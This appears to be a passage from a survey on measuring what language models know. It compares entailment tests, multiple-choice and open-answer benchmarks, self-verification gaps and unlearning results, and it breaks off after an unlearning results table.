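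*LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) notes that the correct labels depend on real-world knowledge as well as the premise. One of its examples, from SNLI, a large collection of entailment items about everyday scenes, has a premise describing a soccer game with several males playing and the hypothesis that some men are playing a sport. The premise doesn't mention that soccer is a sport. An evaluator has to allow this kind of background knowledge while ruling out memory of the fact being tested, and the boundary between the two is not always clear.

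A model may also guess the label from the hypothesis alone. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025), a small classifier trained on SNLI scored 89.4% with the premises and 61.6% without them, compared with 33.3% for random guessing. SNLI describes unnamed people in everyday scenes, so there are few facts to memorize, and the classifier must have learned patterns in how people wrote the hypotheses. An above-chance score without the premise therefore doesn't prove that a model has memorized the fact being tested.

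### From questions to hypotheses

A reading test already contains most of the material for an entailment test. In *Transforming Question Answering Datasets Into Natural Language Inference Datasets*, Demszky, Guu and Liang (2018) merged each question with its answer to form a hypothesis and used the passage as the premise. "Who called Taylor?" and "Liz" become "Liz called Taylor." For hypotheses that the passage does not support, they proposed using wrong options from multiple-choice tests, or answers to questions that the passage leaves open.

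The resulting items have two labels, supported and unsupported, instead of the usual three. The original dataset doesn't record whether a wrong answer contradicts the passage or merely goes beyond it. If a passage says only that a score was negative, a reader can't work out the exact score, but the answer "10" still contradicts the passage.

Demszky and colleagues first wrote grammatical rules for the conversion, then trained a neural model on statements that crowd workers had written or corrected. The model's output exactly matched a human-written statement about half the time. Many of its other statements were also fine, but some changed the facts. One said that a driver "shot into the wall" instead of "crashed into the wall". If the conversion is accurate, an evaluator can present the same statement with the passage as an entailment item, or without it as a claim to verify.

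Mishra, Patel and colleagues (2020), in *Reading Comprehension as Natural Language Inference*, compared the two forms on RACE, a collection of English exams for Chinese students. They trained one copy of the language model RoBERTa on questions followed by an answer option, and another on statements converted from such pairs. The copy trained on questions scored 79.8%, and the one trained on statements scored 82.1%. Statements worked better for questions about which option was true (88.3% against 81.9%), while the question form worked better for questions involving negation (80.9% against 77.8%). Statements also led by ten points on questions about numbers, but that lead amounts to fewer than ten questions.

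Conversion errors make these results harder to interpret. The researchers examined 328 questions on which the two copies disagreed and found that the conversion rules had garbled about half of them. Both copies also supplied the passage and the options, so the comparison tests reading rather than parametric knowledge.

Format can affect social bias too. Akyürek, Paik and colleagues (2022), in *On Measuring Social Biases in Prompt-Based Multi-Task Learning*, gave the model T0 passages that neither supported nor contradicted a stereotype, then tested for the stereotype in both question form and premise-hypothesis form. On a scale where 0 means no leaning and 100 means a stereotyped answer every time, T0 averaged 19.4 in question form and 6.8 in premise-hypothesis form. There were exceptions, such as racial bias on a second benchmark, which was about the same in both forms.

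This experiment measured bias, not knowledge, but the mistake is similar. When the passage doesn't settle the question, the model answers from an association it learned in training. T0 was trained on question answering but not on entailment, and Akyürek and colleagues suspect that it learned some of the bias from the question-answering data. The result may therefore not apply to a model trained on both.

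### Remembered facts and false entailments

McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, tested whether memory affects entailment judgements. They started with pairs such as the premise "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" and the hypothesis "George Bush is a politician from Texas". They then replaced each premise with a random one about the same names, such as "George Bush resided in Texas". A hand check found that 9.6% of the new premises supported their hypotheses. Separately, they asked each model whether the hypothesis alone was true, false or unknown.

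GPT-3.5 accepted 41.3% of the random premises as support when it had labeled the hypothesis true, and 18.8% when it had not. LLaMA-65B and PaLM-540B were also about twice as likely to accept a random premise for a hypothesis they had labeled true as for one they had not. Telling GPT-3.5 to ignore whether the statements were true barely changed its rates, which became 39.0% and 17.6%.

The same model made both judgements, so some of this link might come from wording that leads it to answer yes regardless of content. McKenna and colleagues therefore kept the wording and changed the names. "India exports tons of rice" became "Helsinki exports tons of Granny Smith", with the same change in the hypothesis, so the correct label stayed the same. With well-known replacement names, GPT-3.5 recognised 55.3% of the real entailments, down from 92.3%.

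That drop overstates how much GPT-3.5's accuracy fell. Half of the items were real entailments, so the published precision figures imply that the false-alarm rate also fell, from 56% to 25%. Balanced accuracy fell only from 68% to 65%. The familiar names mainly made GPT-3.5 more likely to answer "yes", whether or not the inference was valid. PaLM's balanced accuracy fell more, from 74% to 65%.

*No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) reports a similar result with claims that had no premise. When the researchers hid the names, a model rejected some true claims about 2020 in which it had been fully confident. Overall accuracy changed by only 3.2 percentage points, because the model's losses on true claims nearly cancelled its gains on false ones.

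McKenna and colleagues also separated items on which memory gives the right answer from those on which it gives the wrong one. "Google bought YouTube" supports "Google owns YouTube", and a model that only remembers who owns YouTube will get this right. If the two sentences swap places, the same model will probably still say yes, which is wrong because owning a company doesn't imply having bought it. On a scale from 0 for random answers to 100 for perfect ones, GPT-3.5 scored 85.0 on the first kind of item and 10.8 on the second.

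Replacing the names with labels such as "location X" narrowed this gap, but the scores were still 67.1 and 18.8, so memory tied to names cannot fully explain it. Word frequency also contributed. With the names masked, the three models were 1.6 to 2.0 times as likely to accept a random premise if its wording was rarer than the hypothesis's.

### Belief and logic in newer models

Logic puzzles show the four combinations more cleanly. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh, 2025) tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms, which are short arguments with two premises and a conclusion. In "All flowers need water; roses need water; therefore roses are flowers", the conclusion is true but does not follow from the premises. In "All mammals walk; whales are mammals; therefore whales walk", the conclusion follows from the premises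 but is false.

On average, the models were 10.8 points more accurate when logic and belief agreed than when they conflicted. The difference was 46.9 points for Llama 3.2 3B but less than two for the four most accurate models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Some of the large differences have little to do with belief. The researchers included versions with nonsense words and counted their conclusions as unbelievable, which made the four groups very unequal. Their totals imply the following sizes:

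| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable or nonsense conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Follows from the premises | 18 | 58 |
| Does not follow | 20 | 64 |

A model that rejected every argument would be right on 64 of the 82 items where logic and belief agree (78%) and on 20 of the 78 where they conflict (26%). It would appear to have a belief bias of 52 points without reading the arguments. Llama 3.2 3B came close to this, accepting only 16% of the valid arguments. Given the overall rates at which it accepted valid and invalid arguments, it would show an apparent bias of about 43 points even if belief had no effect. The low bias figures for the best models are more trustworthy, because those models were right on at least 97% of both sets of items.

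A 2026 competition, SemEval Task 11, avoided the problem by balancing its 960 syllogisms across the four groups, according to *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026). Step-by-step reasoning does not reliably prevent belief bias. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that were told to ignore plausibility and wrote out their reasoning, but still defended invalid arguments whose conclusions were plausible.

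### Filling gaps in the evidence

A premise can also be relevant but incomplete. In *INTEGROUND*, Cheng, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) collected hypotheses that need several pieces of evidence, then removed some of the evidence. These are the results for GPT-4o, with balanced accuracy calculated from the two acceptance rates.

| Source of the hypotheses | Accepted with complete evidence | Accepted with incomplete evidence | Balanced accuracy |
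|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank (school science) | 97.4% | 65.6% | 66% |
| WiCE (claims from Wikipedia) | 68.4% | 14.7% | 77% |
| HotpotQA (multi-step questions) | 82.2% | 25.2% | 79% |
| MuSiQue (multi-step questions) | 48.0% | 15.8% | 66% |

Cheng and colleagues conclude that models fill the gaps from memory. This fits the high figure for school science, which will appear many times in any large model's training data. But GPT-4o's balanced accuracy was the same on EntailmentBank as on MuSiQue, where it rarely accepted incomplete evidence and also rejected half of the complete sets. The main difference between the two was how often it said yes. Testing the model on each hypothesis without evidence would have shown whether it was more likely to accept those it already judged true.

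Some of the gaps are also trivial. The full evidence for "Northern hemisphere will have the most sunlight in summer" includes the statement that a hemisphere is a kind of place, which most people would take for granted. Other gaps are not trivial, as when Claude 3 Sonnet accepted the same hypothesis given only the evidence that the northern hemisphere is a hemisphere of Earth.

In *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) had a model judge a claim against a document and cite the sentences it used. They deleted those sentences and asked again, four times in all. Once the evidence was gone, the model should have answered "not enough information". Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct kept 56% of its original accuracy after the first deletion and 32% after the fourth. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite kept 25% and then less than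 2%. The later figures are more informative because a document often contains a second sentence that supports the same claim.

Ordinary fine-tuning on fact-checking examples made Llama much worse in this respect. It still gave the right verdict on about 86% of claims after four deletions. Deng and colleagues attribute this to memory, but every training example had included enough evidence, so "not enough information" was never the correct answer. The training therefore did little to encourage that answer, and the test became much like claim verification. When the researchers added training examples with the evidence removed, accuracy fell to almost zero after the first deletion, as it should, while accuracy with the full document stayed near 96%.

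The wording of the prompt also affects how often a model answers from memory. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) gave 31 models statements that contradicted facts the models had memorised, and found that rephrasing the question could change this rate by as much as 80 percentage points. Some prompts explicitly call for memory, such as one in *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* (2026) that tells the model to use both the information provided and its "internal knowledge". A model that fills a gap from memory in response to that prompt is following instructions.

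### What an entailment score reveals about memory

A good entailment score is almost no evidence of parametric knowledge. A model can get all four items about Ottawa and Toronto right whether or not it has learned the capital of Canada. The model that Deng and colleagues trained to answer "not enough information" may still be able to state many of the missing facts when asked.

Errors are more informative than correct answers. If a model wrongly labels more true hypotheses than false ones as entailed when all the premises are unrelated, the difference must come from memory or from cues in the hypotheses. A control with changed names can help separate the two. But the difference is a poor estimate of how much the model knows, because a model that follows the instructions well will show no difference however many facts it has stored. To measure knowledge, an evaluator should drop the premise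 and ask whether the hypothesis is true.

Entailment tests are also unreliable for finding out whether a model took a statement from a document or from memory. *Cited but Unused* (2026) changed the relevant value in every passage a model received, so that an answer from memory would conflict with the text. An entailment checker that compared each claim with its cited passage could not distinguish claims made from memory from those based on the passages (AUC 0.53). The failure came from the checker, since a simple text search would have separated the two almost perfectly. The cited passage contained the stated value for 96.5% of the claims based on passages and for none of those made from memory. The paper nevertheless argues that the failure is unavoidable, because a model answering from memory cites a passage that agrees with its answer. In ordinary use, the passage and the model's memory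 do often agree, and then even a perfect checker could not tell which one the model had used.

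## Multiple-choice benchmarks asked again without the options

Many well-known tests of what models know are multiple-choice exams. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) asked models questions from such exams again without the options. Accuracy fell, and some models changed places in the rankings. However, only some questions can be asked this way, and other researchers have found that models that score high in one format usually score high in the other.

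### Answer matching

The model under test reads only the question and replies in its own words. A second model, the matcher, reads the question, the reply and the benchmark's correct option, and decides whether the two answers match. Chandak and colleagues instruct the matcher to accept any wording that covers everything in the correct option, and any number within 1% of the correct one. A reply of "Labrador" therefore matches when the correct option is "dog", but not the reverse.

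The matcher only has to recognise whether a reply paraphrases the reference answer. Grading without a reference is harder, because the model must work out whether the reply is true. Matching takes little compute, and models write shorter replies when they don't see options, so the whole procedure usually takes no more compute than an ordinary multiple-choice test.

### Scoring from the options alone

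The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right option without seeing the question, to measure how well the answer can be guessed from the options alone. They tested it on the options from questions not used in training. The last column below corrects for guessing with the same formula used earlier to estimate how many accepted claims a model knew.

| Benchmark | Blind guessing | Score from the options alone | Share solved beyond guessing |
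|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% | 27% |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 10% | 51% | 46% |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50% | 83% | 66% |
| GoldenSwag | 25% | 93% | 91% |

MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU with ten options instead of four. A language model wrote the extra wrong options, which may be why the right one stands out more. GoldenSwag is a cleaned-up subset of HellaSwag, whose options revealed too much about the answer. The trained model scored even higher on GoldenSwag (93%) than on HellaSwag (87%).

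Some of the clues are simple, as in an MMLU-Pro question about the entropy of an expanding gas, where the right option was "0" and the other nine all had units. But a model that sees the question may not use such clues. Gemma3-27B calculated 2.88 J/K, which was not an option, and chose the nearest, 3.2 J/K. Without training, Qwen3-4B scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. Some of that score may reflect knowledge rather than clues, since a model can pick out the only true statement in a list without seeing the question.

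In *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*, Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025) argue that test designers can fix multiple-choice tests with methods from educational testing. Chandak and colleagues doubt this, because GoldenSwag and TruthfulQA v2 were already attempts to remove such clues.

### Agreement on mathematics problems

The researchers then compared ways of grading on MATH, a set of competition problems whose open answers a program can check reliably. They measured agreement with the program by Scott's π:

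π = (Po − Pe)/(1 − Pe)

Po is the share of problems on which two sets of grades agree, and Pe is the share expected by chance. Correcting for chance matters because, if the model is right 70% of the time, a grader that marks everything right will agree with the truth 70% of the time, though its π is −0.18. The table gives the results for replies by Qwen2.5-7B to the hardest MATH problems.

| Grading method | π |
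|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 compares the open reply with the reference answer | 0.98 |
| Qwen3-1.7B compares the open reply with the reference answer | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 grades the open reply without a reference answer | 0.72 |
| Qwen2.5-7B judges each option true or false by itself | 0.43 |
| Qwen2.5-7B chooses among all the options | 0.26 |
| The option that Qwen2.5-7B gives the highest probability counts as its choice | 0.07 |

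The comparison favours matching because the matcher and the program grade the same reply, while the last three methods require the model to do something new. Even a second open reply to the same problem would not always get the same grade as the first.

A difference in difficulty between the two formats also lowers π. Qwen2.5-7B solved about 52% of the problems without options. In 85% of the cases where its multiple-choice result disagreed with the program, it was right only with options. Together with the π of 0.26, this implies a multiple-choice score of about 76%. With scores that far apart, π could not have exceeded about 0.48, even if the model had chosen the right option for every problem it solved without options.

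Guessing accounts for about half of the gap. A model that solves 52% of the problems and guesses among four options on the rest would score 64%. *HARP* (2024) reports a similar result for another set of mathematics problems, on which Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 64.2% with short answers and about 80% with five options. Guessing would have raised its score to only 71%. Options can also help a model notice a mistake in its working or let it test each candidate in the original equation.

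When Qwen2.5-7B judged each option separately, it passed a problem only if it accepted the right option and rejected all the others. It passed about 50% of the problems, almost the same as its open score. But a π of 0.43 means that the two results disagreed on about 28% of the problems. On roughly 13%, the model judged every option correctly but failed to produce the answer. On roughly 15%, it produced the answer but misjudged at least one option. As with the four open questions in WikiProfile, requiring every judgment to be correct also makes the score look low.

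In *A, B, C, or Stable?*, Hanna and Feng (2026) tried a more lenient version on 1,140 MMLU questions. The model scored each option from 0 to 100 without seeing the others, and the option with the highest score counted as its answer. GPT-4.1 mini answered 82.5% of the questions correctly this way, compared with 81.8% when it saw all the options together. Llama-3.1-8B dropped from 59.1% to 55.9%, but it often gave its top score to more than one option, and tie-breaking decided the result for a fifth of its questions. The method also doesn't work for options such as "all of the above", which mean nothing on their own.

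### Questions with only one answer

Answer matching works only if a question has one correct answer, apart from differences in wording. Suppose an exam asks which of four elements is a noble gas, and the right option is neon. Without the options, a model could correctly answer "helium", and the matcher would mark it wrong. Other questions, such as "Which of the following statements is correct?", make no sense without the options.

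Chandak and colleagues therefore had to discard much of MMLU-Pro. They used DeepSeek-V3 to select about 5,500 of the benchmark's 12,000 questions as answerable without options, then drew a sample of 800, balanced by subject. Two of the researchers checked each question and graded a model's reply to it, using web searches and calculators. Both judged 493 of the 800 to be specific enough and to have only one answer. If the sample was typical of the 5,500, only about 28% of MMLU-Pro can be converted. They also checked all 198 questions in GPQA-Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, and kept 126.

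On the retained questions, recent matchers agreed with a human grader about as well as the two human graders agreed with each other. Multiple choice, option-by-option judging and grading without a reference agreed less well with the human grader. When the strongest models graded without a reference, more than 80% of their errors were wrong replies they marked as correct.

Accuracy on GPQA-Diamond fell by more than 20% without the answer options, and the best model tested scored 60%. A model that can produce 60% of the answers would score about 70% if it guessed the rest from four options, so guessing could explain much of the drop but probably not all of it.

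The researchers compared the two formats on the same questions, so discarding questions did not make the open test harder than the multiple-choice test. It did change the subject matter, because they usually kept questions with numerical answers but discarded many in law, psychology and history. The results therefore apply mainly to science and mathematics, where a wrong answer may come from a faulty calculation instead of a missing fact.

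The way the researchers selected questions may also have hidden part of the drop. They saw a model's reply while deciding whether a question had only one answer. A plausible reply that differed from the reference could have led them to discard the question, while a matching reply gave them no reason to do so. They may therefore have removed more questions that the models had answered wrongly than questions answered correctly.

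### Models that changed places

Chandak and colleagues ranked 17 models in both formats. On the MMLU-Pro questions they kept, R1-Distill Llama 70B and Gemma-3 27B fell considerably in the ranking without the options. On GPQA-Diamond, WizardLM 2 and Llama-4 Scout fell. GPT-4.1 Nano, GPT-4o Mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku rose. Some of these changes were statistically significant. The choice among three matchers made no significant difference.

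Chandak and colleagues suggest that companies tune proprietary models for conversation, which resembles the open format, while some developers of open models pay more attention to multiple-choice scores. The matching rule, which lets a reply include additional correct answers, may also contribute. The matcher is told not to assess correctness, so a reply that lists several candidates might pass. They did not test whether models could exploit this.

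The smaller benchmark has only 126 questions, so an accuracy score of 50% has a standard error of about 4.5 percentage points. Closely matched models could easily swap ranks by chance.

The researchers also ranked the models on all the questions, including those unsuitable for conversion, which they treat as noise that should affect every model alike. Llama-4 Maverick and Qwen3-32B fell sharply on the full MMLU-Pro but not on the selected questions. Unsuitable questions may therefore hurt some models more than others, perhaps because those models tend to give valid answers that differ from the reference.

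### High correlations across models

The main evidence for keeping multiple choice comes from *Multiple-Choice Questions are Efficient and Robust LLM Evaluators* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024). Zhang and colleagues converted GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with open answers, to multiple choice, using wrong answers from 60 models as the distractors. Across models, scores on the open and multiple-choice versions had an average correlation of 0.859. Choosing new distractors and reordering the options typically moved a model's score by only about one point. For one model, the multiple-choice version took 13 minutes to run and the open version took seven hours. The same team also made the multiple-choice version of MATH that Chandak and colleagues used.

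Two features of the experiment probably lowered the correlation. The models wrote out their working in the open version but had to choose a letter immediately in the multiple-choice version. They also lost marks in the open version if they didn't put their answer in the expected form. However, the correlation depended on good distractors, and it fell to 0.705 when Zhang and colleagues used random numbers near the right answer instead.

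Later work found similar results. *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory* (2025) reports that removing the options from a machine-written mathematics test raised the error rate from 77% to 87%. The correlation used to measure the test's effectiveness barely changed, from 0.935 to 0.915. *From Understanding to Generation* (2025) reports strong correlations between the formats while models are still in training. Fraunhofer IIS's *Cheaper AI Evaluation During Training* recommends multiple choice as an early, approximate sign of progress. The format may be less useful late in training, because scores on the multiple-choice version of GSM8K rose quickly at first and then more slowly.

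These correlations compare overall scores. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Can multiple-choice questions really be useful in detecting the abilities of LLMs?*, compared nine models' answers to identical questions and found a relatively low correlation between multiple-choice and long-form answers. Both findings can be true, because two models may each fail different questions in the two formats and still rank in the same order.

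### Questions about images

Removing the options can change how models rank. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models that answer questions about images, with and without options. It compared the two rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if every pair of models keeps its order and 0 if as many pairs swap as keep it. τ was 0.67 on the V\*Bench dataset, 0.52 on HRBench-4K and only 0.09 on A-OKVQA. Qwen2.5-VL had the highest average score on A-OKVQA with options (86.8%) and the lowest without them (30.3%).

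The effect of removing the options is probably smaller than this fall suggests. A-OKVQA tests general knowledge, and the researchers describe no step that removed questions with several acceptable answers. They used the same language model to turn each correct option into a reference sentence and to grade the replies. On V\*Bench, which already had open reference answers, three of the seven models lost less than a point or improved.

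The multiple-choice ranking was also unstable. Rosenthal and colleagues averaged each model's score over 48 ways of labelling and separating the options. LLaVA-OV scored about 91% on A-OKVQA in its best format and 3.8% in its worst, where only 4.4% of its replies were valid option labels. Its average therefore depends heavily on how often it replied with an acceptable label, which has little to do with its knowledge of the picture.

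### Why the order can change at the top

A correlation across many models mostly reflects the large differences between weak and strong ones. Suppose multiple-choice scores in a group of models have a standard deviation of 10 points and a correlation of 0.859 with open scores, and both follow a bell curve. Two models 20 points apart on multiple choice will then rank in the opposite order on the open test about 1% of the time, compared with about 41% for two models 2 points apart. The best models are often that close. If the standard deviation of their multiple-choice scores is a third of the whole group's, the correlation among them falls to about 0.49, even though the relationship between the formats is the same.

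Hanna and Feng's results show the same pattern on a small scale. They gave four models the same MMLU questions with options, first asking for an immediate choice and then for reasoning before the choice.

| Model | Immediate choice | Choice after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.5% | 86.8% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 81.8% | 89.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.3% | 75.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.1% | 65.6% |

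The correlation between the two columns is 0.96, but the top two models swap places. The margins of error for those two models overlap in both columns, so the swap could be due to chance.

A small lead can also depend on answers that change when the options are reordered. When Hanna and Feng rotated the options, GPT-4.1 mini changed its immediate choice at least once on 20% of the questions, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so on 23%. They then had GPT-4.1 mini answer without seeing the options and match its answer to one of them afterwards. It changed its choice on only 13% of the questions, but its accuracy stayed at about 82%. When a program matched the same answers to the options by text similarity, accuracy dropped to 47%, so a poor matching method can lower a score far more than removing the options does.

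## Cases where verification shows no more than generation

In most of the experiments so far, models were better at judging or choosing answers than at producing them. Several others showed no such advantage, or the opposite. Much of the disagreement comes from different definitions of verification.

### Models that check their own answers

The clearest null result comes from Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*. They were studying self-improvement, in which a model writes many answers, judges them and then trains on the ones it judges best. This works only if the selected answers are better than the rest, so they defined the generation-verification gap as

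gap = accuracy of the answers that pass the filter − accuracy of all the answers

Each model wrote 128 answers to every question. It then labelled each answer "Correct" or "Incorrect", and the probability of "Correct" was the answer's score. One filter kept the highest-scoring fifth of the answers to each question, and another kept every answer that scored at least 0.8. The table shows the results for the Qwen-2 models on 3,610 items from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches.

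| Model | Accuracy of all answers | Gap, keeping the top fifth | Gap, keeping scores of at least 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2 0.5B | 6.5% | −0.06 points | −0.05 points |
| Qwen-2 1.5B | 13.9% | 0.04 points | 0.02 points |
| Qwen-2 7B | 29.1% | 0.79 points | −0.05 points |
| Qwen-2 72B | 41.5% | 0.28 points | −0.05 points |

Song and colleagues tested 21 models from six families this way and found gaps from −2.31 to 0.79 points. Yet keeping the top fifth of answers raised the Qwen-2 models' accuracy on GSM8K's school mathematics problems by 2.4 to 5.3 points, so these models can judge some kinds of answers. The researchers' explanation is that a model can answer a trivia question only if it has learned the fact, and if it hasn't, checking adds nothing.

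This measure demands more than claim verification does. Suppose that a share p of the answers to a question are right, and that the filter keeps a share H of the right answers and a share FA of the wrong ones. The accuracy of the remaining answers is

pH / (pH + (1 − p)FA)

If p is 40%, H is 80% and FA is 12%, filtering raises accuracy to 82%. But filtering cannot change the accuracy on a question if the answers to it are all right or all wrong. For example, a model might give the same answer every time it is asked a given question, be right on 40% of questions, and correctly judge every answer it gives. Its balanced accuracy as a verifier would be 100%, but keeping the top fifth of its answers to each question would leave its accuracy at 40%.

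Song and colleagues note that a model needs varied answers as well as good judgement to improve itself. A near-zero gap between verification and generation does not show whether variety or judgement was missing. Even a real advantage in judgement may bring little improvement, as happened when the classifier in *Inside-Out* chose among a model's samples.

The wrong answers are also unusually hard for the model to reject, because it assigned them high probability. If a false association led it to write "BMW", the same association will probably lead it to accept "BMW". An evaluator who supplies "Berlin" as the capital of France sets a much easier test.

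The verification method could also explain the results for Natural Questions, which use only immediate labels. On GSM8K, filtering by immediate labels lowered the accuracy of Qwen-1.5 14B by 5.6 points, while letting the model reason before each verdict raised it by 1.8 points. But this explanation is weak for the Qwen-2 models, whose immediate labels did help on mathematics.

Davidson and colleagues offer another explanation with their finding that the gap between verification and generation exists only when a model has had moderate exposure to a fact. In their tests of deployed models, older and less-covered events tended to produce either two low scores or a gap. The two scores met for recent share prices but never for lottery numbers. An average over Natural Questions would mix facts with different levels of exposure and shrink the gap.

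Mixing probably isn't the whole explanation. The Qwen-2 models answer between 7% and 41% of the questions correctly, so at least some of the models should have many facts in the middle range. Davidson and colleagues also tested supplied answers and did not try selecting among a model's own answers. Applying Song and colleagues' filter to the invented facts at each stage of training would show whether the gap disappears because of the facts or because of the measure.

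Davidson and colleagues define a gap for a model's own answers, but it can differ from the one Song and colleagues define in *Mind the Gap*. Davidson and colleagues subtract the model's accuracy at answering from its accuracy at judging its own answers. A model that answers correctly 40% of the time and rejects every answer is right in 60% of its judgements, so its gap is 20 points. Under Song and colleagues' definition, it has no gap, because identical verdicts can't be used to choose between answers.

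A task can be easy to check in principle and still show no gap between verification and generation. Song and colleagues tested models on four-by-four Sudoku puzzles, where checking a solution means looking for repeated numbers. Filtering added 17 points to Qwen-2 72B's accuracy of 8.8%, but did not improve the accuracy of the three smaller models.

### Many acceptable answers, but only one correct option

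West, Lu and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Generative AI Paradox* that models can generate text they do not understand, because their training rewards them for reproducing what experts write. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tasks from 13 language datasets, covering dialogue, reading, summaries, common sense and inference. In one version, the model wrote a response and crowd workers judged whether it was acceptable. In the other, the model chose a response from a list.

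For the human baseline on both versions, workers judged human-written responses by the same standard and also did the choosing task. On ten of the 13 datasets, at least one model beat people at writing but did worse than them at choosing. Both models did so on seven of the ten.

This is a comparison with people, so it does not require a model to choose less accurately than it writes. In a parallel experiment with images, raw scores were mostly higher for choosing than for generating. The image generator Midjourney produced a matching picture for 63–85% of prompts, depending on the dataset, and the best separate image-text matching model picked the right picture from two in 85–88% of cases. Guessing would be right half the time, and after correcting for this, choosing scores higher than generating on two of the four datasets and lower on the other two.

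West and colleagues had to make the wrong options themselves for two language datasets, including XSUM, a collection of news articles with one-sentence summaries. The easy wrong options were summaries of other articles. To make the hard ones, they replaced up to two names or other entities in the article with others from the same article, then had GPT-4 summarize the altered text. GPT-4 chose the right summary every time when the wrong options were easy, but only 19% of the time when they were hard. How well it seems to understand a summary therefore depends heavily on the wrong options.

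This is a good reply to the XSUM result but not to the whole paper. The researchers made hard options for only two of the 13 datasets, and people remained accurate when given the same options. GPT-4 evidently had trouble noticing small changes in a long text.

GPT-4 wrote the hard wrong summaries and people wrote the right ones, so GPT-4 may also have chosen some wrong summaries for their style. In a separate comparison, workers often preferred GPT-4's responses to human ones because they were longer, more elegant and more informative, and GPT-4 may share that bias. Having GPT-4 write the right summaries as well would test this.

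A more general reason for the result is that many of these tasks have several good answers. A conversation can continue in dozens of sensible ways, and the workers would accept any of them, but the choosing test has only one correct option. Most factual questions, such as what the capital of France is, have only one right answer even when the model writes its own.

An additional experiment in the paper supports this explanation. GPT-4 had to write text under strict constraints, such as a ten-word sentence with "soft", "beach" and "math" as its third, seventh and tenth words. It was often better at telling whether its text met the constraints than at meeting them. A factual question is more like these tasks than like an open conversation. Many of the 13 datasets supply a text to work from, so the paper offers little evidence about parametric knowledge.

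### Yes-or-no questions with a hidden step

A yes-or-no question can still require the model to recall a fact that the question does not mention. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, studied such questions by training small models on the biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography gave a birth date, a birth city, a university, a major, an employer and a place of work. They then trained the models to answer questions about half of the people and tested them on the other half. To succeed, a model had to answer familiar kinds of questions using facts that had appeared only in the biographies.

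After training, the models could name everyone's birth month with 100% accuracy, but they failed when asked whether a person was born in an even-numbered month. They had 25,000 examples to learn from, far more than they should have needed to sort twelve months into two groups. They succeeded if they wrote down the month before answering, but training them to do this did not help when they had to answer immediately.

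Comparing people was just as difficult. When the models had to choose which of two people ranked higher on an attribute with 100 possible values, they did barely better than chance after 2.5 million examples.

The models could produce the month but could not answer a yes-or-no question about it. The table shows why this is not evidence against verification. Its example is Anya, one of the invented people, who was born in October.

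| Question | Does it supply the month? | What the model must do |
|---|---|---|
| In which month was Anya born? | No | Recall October and write it |
| Was Anya born in October? | Yes | Check the supplied month against what it has stored |
| Was Anya born in an even month? | No | Recall October without writing it, then work out whether its number is even |

The question about even months requires the same recall as the open question, plus another step. Only "Was Anya born in October?" asks the model to verify the stored fact itself, and that is not one of the four kinds of task Allen-Zhu and Li studied. So their result doesn't show that models fail to benefit from a supplied answer.

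The difficulty lies in using a fact from memory before stating it, not in the extra step itself. GPT-4 could tell whether two numbers up to 12 had an even sum without writing the sum down. A model showed the same problem when it could give a full birth date but not the year alone. The date always began with the month and day, and the model apparently had to write those to reach the year.

Allen-Zhu and Li found similar failures in the 2023 version of GPT-4, and again in GPT-4 and Llama-3 in May 2024. A model that thinks before it answers can write the month in its thinking, so the problem arises mainly when an evaluator asks for an immediate reply. It can still affect a true-or-false test if many of the claims are like "Anya was born in the 1990s" rather than the stored fact itself, "Anya was born on October 2, 1996." Such a test may miss facts that the model can state in full.

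### True-or-false answers after unlearning

Unlearning is training meant to remove chosen knowledge from a model. In *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) tested it on claims from scientific papers. The main dataset contains 170 claims from 76 computer science papers in the OLMo models' training data. GPT-5 wrote eight questions for each claim, two in each of four formats. In the least familiar format, assertion-reason, the model must judge whether two statements are true and whether one explains the other.

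The researchers divided the questions into two sets about the same claims. They trained OLMo-3-7B-Instruct to forget one set and tested it on both. The table gives the error rates for gradient difference, a method that makes the target answers less likely while trying to preserve other answers.

| Set the model trained to forget | Set tested | Multiple choice | True or false | Fill in the blank | Assertion-reason |
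|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 15.2% | 67.3% | 38.6% | 50.6% |
| 1 | 2 | 6.5% | 0.0% | 17.3% | 17.6% |
| 2 | 2 | 2.9% | 49.5% | 11.8% | 20.6% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.7% | 1.0% | 7.9% | 19.4% |

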